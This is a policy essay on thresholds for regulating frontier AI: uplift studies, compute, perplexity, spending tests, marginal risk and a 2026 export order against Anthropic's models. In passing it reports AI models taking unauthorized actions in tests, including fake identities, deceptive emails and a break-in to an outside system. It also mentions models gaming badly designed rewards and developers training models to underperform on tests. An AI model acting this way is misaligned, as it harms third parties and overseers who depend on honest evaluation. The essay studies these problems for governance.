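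The results depended heavily on the choice of pass mark, however. Under the 10-point rule, a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 11% would not count as giving material uplift, although the attacker would be more than five times as likely to succeed. Many regulators would want to know about an increase of that size for an attack that could kill hundreds of people.

The benchmarks from past plots are less reliable. The radiological figure comes from only 42 plots, three of which led to the use of a weapon. The chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed the radiological benchmark but fell far short of their own. The benchmarks also don't measure uplift, because they apply only to plans made with the model, with no comparison to the control arm.

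The experts disagreed widely. For biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while counterterrorism experts put it at 19.6%. The study used the lower figure, which was below the 4% benchmark. The average of the two, about 11%, would have been well above it.

Participants in the crossover arm had up to four extra hours to improve their plans. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Requiring uplift in both comparisons guards against this, but the paper describes the radiological uplift mainly in plans written from scratch, so it is hard to tell how clearly that result met the requirement.

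Gupta and colleagues think the most basic limitation is that nobody carried out the plans, so every score is an expert's guess about what would happen. They also expect their pass marks to need adjusting as models improve.

After the tests, Amazon trained the model not to give the kinds of help with radiological attacks that it had given, and updated its content filters. A retest found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That result is reassuring about the product Amazon sells, but the change probably reflects better safeguards more than lost knowledge. If someone stole the model and removed its safeguards, the first result would better indicate what the stolen copy could do. A capability threshold therefore has to specify whether testers leave the safeguards on, and a regulator who wants to know what such a copy could do would need tests with them off.

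### Thresholds in words

Most leading developers have adopted capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI released Astra, which Axios describes as the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk threshold.

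Gupta and colleagues compare the wording of several companies' frameworks, in editions from 2023 (Anthropic) to 2026 (Meta). Amazon's concerns a "non-subject matter expert" who could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Anthropic's used the word "significantly" and referred to people with undergraduate-level training, and OpenAI's refers to "novice actors". Meta's measures uplift against textbooks, the internet and existing AI.

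These differences can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Of the frameworks compared, only Amazon's explicitly requires the help to be reliable enough to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. A model that occasionally helped a novice build a working weapon could fall below Amazon's threshold but above another company's. Meta's stricter baseline also makes a new model's uplift look smaller.

Words such as "significantly" also leave a lot of room for judgment. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 improved biological planning by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. Two honest reviewers could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether either model had crossed the threshold. The company that decides also sells the model, and outsiders struggle to check its decision. Gupta and colleagues note that a review of companies' model reports found none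 that met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

Under Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is subject to stricter rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is only presumed to have them. When the European Commission considers designating a model on other grounds, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and number of individual and business users.

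Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the annex gives no weights for its criteria and no minimum level of capability, so developers have only the compute figure to judge whether their model is capable enough to qualify. The European Commission's research center has been trying to fill this gap. In October 2025 it published six outside studies, including one on how to identify high-impact capabilities and another on what safety benchmarks can contribute. Until the Commission settles on a method, the EU will rely mostly on compute to apply a threshold that is in principle about capability.

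### How much effort testers put in

Even with an exact pass mark, whether a model passes can depend on how long the testers let it work. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on how many tokens a model could use per task. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. On a harder exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens.

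AISI summarizes a model's skill by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. The best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The same models would therefore fall below an 8-hour regulatory threshold if tested with the smaller budget and above it if tested with the larger one.

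Small token budgets also distort comparisons between models, because newer models tend to benefit more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, progress in hacking looked about 60% faster when AISI measured it with the larger budget. The problem gets worse as models take on longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. A test that could rule out a model's ability to do a week's worth of expert hacking would therefore need to allow billions of tokens for each attempt.

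More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

A capability threshold for hacking should therefore state a budget as well as a task and a pass mark. The budget could reasonably be set at what a serious attacker could afford, though that amount buys more tokens as prices fall. It is better to test at several budgets and check whether the score is still rising, as AISI does, than to rely on a single budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the regulator knows only that the model is at least that good.

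### Testing comes late and carries risks

A regulator can't test a model before it exists. By the time a model is finished, the developer has spent the money on training, its staff may be using the model, and a thief may have copied it. The US framework makes this worse because, according to Nolan, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than early versions. A capability test alone can't easily meet De Mooy's demand that developers be able to predict their obligations before training ends.

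Developers can test unfinished versions of a model during training, which gives some warning, but its hacking skill may improve greatly in the last stages. They can also start taking precautions when a model comes within some margin of the threshold, though a margin has the same drawback here as it does with compute.

Testing can also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Testers remove a model's safeguards and give it realistic tools to find out what it can do. AISI gave models internet access and turned off key safeguards in July 2026 tests, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's system during a separate hacking test because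 a contractor had accidentally left it with internet access. Better isolation should prevent many such accidents, but it also makes tests less realistic.

### Perplexity as an early measure

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would be available earlier than a hacking test and would track ability more closely than compute does. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. The formula is:

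perplexity = e^loss, where loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers measure it on the base model, meaning the model after pre-training but before reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity and other evaluations to set a series of capability thresholds. A developer would cross each one only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal is mostly about keeping control of very capable AI, and misuse is a secondary concern.

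Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a developer trains an equally good base model with a tenth of the compute, the compute total drops but the perplexity doesn't change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who prefers it to compute for this reason.

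Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss doesn't measure what happens during reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply from IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

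| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

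Kaplan has two other objections. Once loss becomes a limit, developers will have a reason to manipulate it, and loss is easier to game than other measures. A cap on pre-training would also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading models gained 10 points a year, models at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5. This suggests that a cap could slow progress by about half at most, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models or would hold once a cap was in force.

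Perplexity has a more basic defect as a measure of misuse risk because it measures general ability to predict text. Moonshot's removal of hacking material made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking but probably had little effect on its perplexity on ordinary text. A regulator worried about hackers would learn more from a hacking test. Kaplan's alternative is a mix of measures, including benchmarks of the fully trained model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. This takes more work than calculating a single number and gives up much of the early warning that made perplexity attractive.

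### Bans based on "precursor" traits

Where a capability test sets its threshold matters most when models above it are banned. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits. Banning precursors has a rationale, since a ban imposed only after superintelligence existed would come too late. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

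The objection's success depends on how much of a trait a system must have. Today's models have many abilities to some degree, including planning, writing software and acting without supervision. If a law listed traits without a test and a pass mark for each, prosecutors and judges would have to decide how much is too much. Vague wording is tolerable in a rule that requires a safety report, because the burden on a wrongly included developer is modest, but in a ban it could make a developer withdraw a harmless product.

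## The case for a line that follows the leading models or the largest developers

A fixed pass mark, like a fixed compute threshold, describes the frontier in the year it was set. Some lawmakers and researchers would therefore define a frontier model by how close it is to the current leading models, so that the threshold moves without a new law. Others would regulate the few companies that spend the most on building AI, whatever the properties of their individual models.

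### "The most advanced models" in EU law

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, without giving a number. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase, so a model that would have qualified in 2024 might not qualify if released today. A moving threshold keeps the strictest duties on models with new abilities, which outsiders have had the least time to study.

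The presumption attached to 10^25 FLOP doesn't move unless the Commission changes it, so as the leaders pull ahead, more and more ordinary models will cross it. Their providers can try to rebut the presumption, in four steps:

1. The provider notifies the Commission, sometimes before training starts, because developers allocate compute in advance.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished.
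3. The Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The burden of proof is on the provider, and a model far above 10^25 has a harder case to make. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.
4. If the provider wins, the duties end. It must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

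A provider can't avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission holds that a highly capable model still poses systemic risk after its developer has reduced that risk, though the safeguards count towards the provider's duty to manage it. This position is reasonable because safeguards can fail and somebody has to test them, but it gives a model with strong safeguards the same classification as an equally capable model with none.

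The outcome of a rebuttal is also hard to predict. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the criteria as qualitative and discretionary. The results will be visible, however, because *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The US government's test for frontier models, by contrast, is classified.

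### Turning the comparison into a score

One of the outside studies for the Commission's research center offers a more exact method. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmarks into one number and compare it with the score of a reference model. They choose the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which models differ most. Their illustration uses four tests. To score a model, the regulator multiplies each result by its weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The last two columns show an invented model:

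| Test | Weight | Model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad knowledge** (MMLU-Pro) | 2.60 | 75% | 1.95 |
| **Graduate-level science** (GPQA-diamond) | 3.27 | 50% | 1.64 |
| **Hard mathematics** (MATH-level-5) | 2.30 | 60% | 1.38 |
| **Programming** (HumanEval) | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

The products add up to about 6.75, so the model scores about 1.50. With GPT-4o as the reference model, the threshold is 0.99, and the model qualifies. If the regulator later switches to a reference model that gets 85%, 75%, 90% and 95%, the threshold rises to about 3.36, and the first model no longer qualifies, although it hasn't changed.

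Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and accept that some models will drop out as a result. They leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, which has to weigh law, policy and risk. The formula therefore compares models consistently, but it doesn't determine how good a model must be to count as one of the most advanced.

Developers could also train a model to do badly on the chosen tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would put off customers, and that if the regulator gets a better result with the same method, that result should count. A developer that gives its model away has less reason to worry about losing customers.

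### A line one order of magnitude behind the leader

Regulators could make the comparison with training compute instead. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, study "frontier-connected thresholds", which cover models close to the largest training run so far. In their main example, "close" means within one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten:

threshold = compute of the largest training run to date ÷ 10

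If the leading model was trained with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. It rises to 4 × 10^26 FLOP if a rival then releases a model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Invented model | Training compute | Leader at 10^27 FLOP | Leader at 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| **B** | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered |
| **C** | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |

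A line that follows the leading models appeals to a regulator because it keeps the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a line would cover a stable number of new models each year, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep growing. A small agency could plan its staffing around that stable number and would not spend time on models far behind the leading ones.

However, the rule still relies on compute, which is an imperfect proxy for capability. Model C could be the best of the three at hacking if its developer used better methods. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

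A moving compute line also gives up some of the predictability that makes a fixed one attractive. The developer of model B would start training believing that the rules applied, but a competitor's announcement could exempt the model before it was finished. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the regulator would need confidential figures from the leader to work out which other models the rules covered. It would also have to decide whether to count a very large model that a company uses only internally. One wasteful training run could raise the threshold for the whole industry, and a company could exempt its own older models by training a much larger one.

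### Models that drop out while still dangerous

The main objection to any relative line is that a model doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one. If a model could help a novice make a weapon before the threshold moved, it can still do so afterward. If its parameters are public, copies will also remain in circulation.

The EU's procedure is more cautious than the simple formula. The Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, so a model that qualified then doesn't automatically stop being covered when others overtake it. If the Commission has itself designated a model, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. Models would drop out more easily under Hobbhahn and colleagues' regular updates.

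Supporters of a relative line can reply that much of what frontier laws require, such as testing a model and publishing a report, happens around its release, so that work is already done if the law stops covering the model a year later. This reply doesn't work for duties that matter for as long as the model exists, including protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents.

Supporters of this kind of line could also argue that an older model adds little danger once a stronger one is available. That depends on whether attackers can use the stronger one. If its safeguards work and the older model's don't, the older model may still be more useful to them.

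If models stayed under the rules permanently once they qualified, the list would grow with every release and the regulator's workload would no longer be steady. A better compromise is to let the expensive duties lapse when a model falls behind, while keeping the duties to secure it and report incidents. This still wouldn't help with an open-weight model that anyone can already download.

### An official definition with regular updates

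The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, define frontier models and regularly update the definition. CAISI would consult industry and base the definition on the capabilities that could lead to mass casualties or similar harm. The proposal is partly meant to keep state, federal and foreign definitions from diverging. A bipartisan draft bill in the House, the Great American AI Act, would instead copy California's 10^26 threshold.

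A definition can be dynamic only if someone has the power to change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds without a new act of the European Parliament. California's law gives no official a similar power. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that legislators removed a clause that would have let the attorney general make rules, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

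The Center for Data Innovation proposes tying the definition to dangerous capabilities while keeping the category to a relatively small number of models. CAISI could do both only while few models have dangerous capabilities. If fifty models could help somebody carry out a mass-casualty attack, CAISI would have to either list all fifty or raise the threshold and exclude some of them. The Center doesn't say which CAISI should do.

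### Revenue and spending tests

California's SB 53 applies its most demanding requirements only to frontier developers whose gross revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the revenues of affiliates, including parent companies and subsidiaries, count too. A rich company therefore can't avoid these requirements by moving its AI research into a small subsidiary. New York and Illinois use the same $500 million figure.

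Revenue is easy to check, and a company with that much can afford lawyers and safety testers. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the resulting law for leaving room to experiment, but raises the concern that the compute threshold will go out of date. Revenue is a weak measure of danger because it counts sales of any product and misses a start-up that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on training before it sells anything.

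Spending is a better guide to what a company is building. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would cover a developer that has built at least one model with $5 million or more of compute and whose models from the past 12 months used $100 million or more in total. The bill has no FLOP threshold and values compute at cloud prices at the time of use, so the threshold allows more compute as hardware gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, or 2.9 × 10^26 if the price halves.

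CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests that the low $5 million figure is aimed at cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost $6 million. As of mid-2026 the bill was not close to approval. Other laws could usefully copy its requirement that covered developers regularly report on whichever of their models, released or not, would be most dangerous without adequate safeguards. A regulator would then have some idea of what a thief could do with a stolen model.

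Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base the test almost entirely on the developer rather than the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, which it has since turned into a draft federal bill, combines criteria for models and developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers developers that train very large models and have either high AI revenue or high research spending, so a start-up with no sales could qualify through its research spending.

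| Proposal or law | Test of the company | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| **California, New York and Illinois** (heaviest duties) | Over $500 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations |
| **Michigan bill** | At least $100 million of compute used for models in 12 months | At least one model with $5 million of compute |
| **Ball and Ramakrishnan** | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | None |
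| **Anthropic's framework** | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Very large model |

The revenue test in the three state laws only narrows the set of companies that the compute threshold covers. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no obligations under these laws if it has never trained a model above 10^26 operations. The Michigan bill and the proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan can cover a company even if each of its models uses fairly little compute.

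### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the properties of a single model are a poor guide to the risks its developer creates. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule that covers OpenAI as a company covers o1-mini and anything else OpenAI builds.

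Some dangers also come from several models together, or from something other than a model, and a duty to test each new model would not catch them. Suppose a developer has a highly skilled AI agent that lacks information about making pathogens, and a weaker model that can supply it. Each might pass a safety test alone, but they could be dangerous together. A spy could also steal the developer's training methods, or an employee could sabotage its security.

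Under a company test, the regulator also does not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain and combine their models. It can instead require a report every few months on whatever the company has built.

Their best argument is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under regulation. A company that the law already covers because of its spending has less reason to avoid looking. This incentive is a serious problem for the capability thresholds that most leading developers have adopted, because developers do much of the testing.

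Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which US law largely regulates as companies, rather than with drug makers, whose products regulators approve one by one. What a drug maker does after shipping a drug doesn't usually make it riskier, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The bank comparison fits a model that a company runs on its own servers well, because the company can change the safeguards or stop monitoring users at any time. An open-weight model is more like a drug, because better management at the developer can't make copies safer once people have downloaded them.

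The obvious way to evade a spending test is to split a company into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, as in banking and labor law. Such a split would also be easy to spot because there are so few developers at the frontier.

Covering the largest developers also fits the purpose of the state laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 and similar laws, explains that the California law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If the aim is to gather evidence, it makes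 sense to start with the largest developers because they have the most to disclose, though the state will learn the least about developers the law doesn't cover.

### Small companies and foreign laboratories

The main weakness of a company test is that it can miss small developers. A small company could fine-tune or distill a model with strong hacking skills and release it without safeguards, while its revenue and spending stayed far below every figure in the table. Revenue is especially misleading for open-weight models, since a developer can give a model to millions of people and earn almost nothing from it.

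California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing an earlier bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. To address this, a draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature if poorly funded developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, CSIS reports. The state would still have needed new legislation to cover those developers, and the final bill omitted the clause.

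Rules are also harder to enforce against foreign developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the compute threshold, although CAISI's tests had found them much easier to jailbreak than similar US models. A lower threshold would have formally covered them, but a US state has little power over a Chinese company with no local office, and a fine doesn't recall a model people have already downloaded. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, but EU regulators face the same limits on recalling a model.

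Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this objection. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they expect that regulating companies will still be necessary but no longer enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. A separate set of rules for the companies developing those models might work while their number is manageable. If there were too many, governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, using the most advanced models for defense.

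## The case for judging each model by the risk it adds

Some researchers conclude that regulators should base a developer's duties on how much harm a release would let people do that they couldn't do before, whether or not the model counts as "frontier". They reason that a small company's cheap model can make a new kind of harm possible, while a rich company's huge model can give attackers nothing they didn't already have.

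### How to assess marginal risk

The idea of judging a model by the risk it adds comes from the debate about open-weight models. Critics often showed that such a model could explain something dangerous without checking whether the same information could be found with a search engine. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the counterargument back to a policy brief that urged people to compare open-weight models with closed ones or with older technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that comparison into six steps and applied them to two kinds of misuse.

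| Step | Searching software for flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Name the threat** | Hackers, small groups and states | Mostly individuals and online groups |
| **2. Existing risk** | Attackers already have automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| **3. Existing defenses** | Layered security, patches, rewards for reporting flaws | Takedowns by online platforms |
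| **4. Added risk** | No known successful use of open-weight models by attackers | Much easier for non-experts, with real victims |
| **5. Ease of new defenses** | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because people already have the models |
| **6. Assumptions** | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Safeguards on future models won't fix old ones |
| **Result in 2024** | Low | Considerable |

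The image case is a good argument for judging each model by the risk it adds, because a regulator who looked only at frontier models would have overlooked a harm that was already happening. Many of the image generators could run on a phone, so they were far too small to reach any compute threshold, and a test of hacking or weapons knowledge would have missed them too.

The hacking result is out of date. Anthropic now rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that their result assumed no dramatic change in the balance between attack and defense. Any assessment of marginal risk goes out of date, and Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially.

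Steps 2 to 5 are easier to follow with numbers. These are invented:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the new model** | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| **With the new model** | 120 | 5% | 6 |
| **With the new model, after defenders adapt** | 120 | 3% | 3.6 |

The release adds four successful attacks a year at first and 1.6 once defenders have adapted. If a rival's model had already raised the yearly total to 5.5, the new release would add only 0.5 at first.

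Few assessments are this complete. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six skipped some of the steps or covered them only partly. They say these gaps leave the studies insufficient to show that open-weight models increase risk, but stress that the gaps don't make the studies wrong. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline. OpenAI made such a comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

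Even a complete assessment isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps don't show how to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### From a reason to wait to a scale of duties

The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), built its report on open-weight models around the same idea. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for powerful open-weight models than for each of closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open-weight models already in circulation. Most researchers study models that are already out, so they might find evidence for restricting a model only after its release. NTIA also calls marginal risks "extremely difficult" to quantify, as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White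 House* (2024).

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concludes that the government should not restrict open weights for now, but should collect evidence and stay ready to act. Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* notes that one thing to track was how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the nonprofit-style enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026, uses that gap to set duties. An open-weight release that exceeds the best closed models calls for the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A release at the same level calls for standard tests and shared safety guidance. For a release well below that level, simplified tests and self-regulation are enough.

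The framework then sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model in full. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, as with GLM-5.3, whose weights became public only after vetted security partners had examined it and safety evaluations were complete. Developers should suspend the release of a red model, which crosses a fixed threshold for a danger such as biological weapons. Testers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do by retraining it.

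A new model's marginal risk depends on how far it exceeds the models attackers can already use, although its distance from the closed frontier is more convenient to measure. Suppose the best closed model scores 90 on a hacking test, the best existing open-weight model scores 60, and a new open-weight model scores 80. The new model is 10 points behind the frontier, but if the closed model's safeguards work, it is 20 points ahead of anything an attacker can use freely. A regulator who cares about added harm should measure from the strongest model that attackers can use, which is harder to identify than the strongest model overall.

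### The June 2026 export order

Marginal risk was central to the first case in which the US government forced a leading AI model off the market. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The two were the same underlying model, as were the later 5.2 versions, but Mythos had looser safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

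*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved to reconstruct what followed. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem on June 11. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix it or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

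Anthropic argued that the bypass had given the researchers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the software flaws in a demonstration it reviewed as minor and already known, and notes that the same level of skill was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, gives more detail. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic lists could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

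More than 40 security specialists made a similar case in an open letter, described in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They added that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

Officials rejected the comparison. One told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, it mattered little that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's findings, because the danger came from what else the underlying model could do.

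Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a stronger claim by administration officials that the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If so, Anthropic's comparison would have failed, since no other public model had those abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who led the open letter, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

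Outsiders can't settle the dispute because so much of the evidence is second-hand. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that much of it comes from people with a stake in how the public understands the case. The government didn't publish Lutnick's letter, although Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials. White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, but a source close to the company denied this to Fox Business.

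The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing a single source, that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If either report is right, showing that other models could match Fable 5's answers addressed only part of the government's concern.

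Hoefer sees two theories of control behind the dispute. Under an incremental-risk theory, the government restricts a model only if it gives adversaries something they can't get elsewhere. Under a capability-based theory, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting a model. The first theory avoids imposing costs on US companies when a determined adversary could use another model. The second lets the government act sooner, which matters because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. It is also easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do.

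Anthropic had the better case on the narrow question of what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. But a full assessment of marginal risk would also have estimated how likely someone was to find a broader bypass and how much damage they could then do, and neither side published such an estimate. A minor bypass is weak evidence that a serious one exists, but even a small chance matters when the model behind the safeguards is much better at hacking than anything else available.

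The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export license. The department had often used this power to require licenses for chip exports to particular customers in China, but never so broadly.

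The government relaxed the order on June 26, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to quickly share information about serious bypasses.

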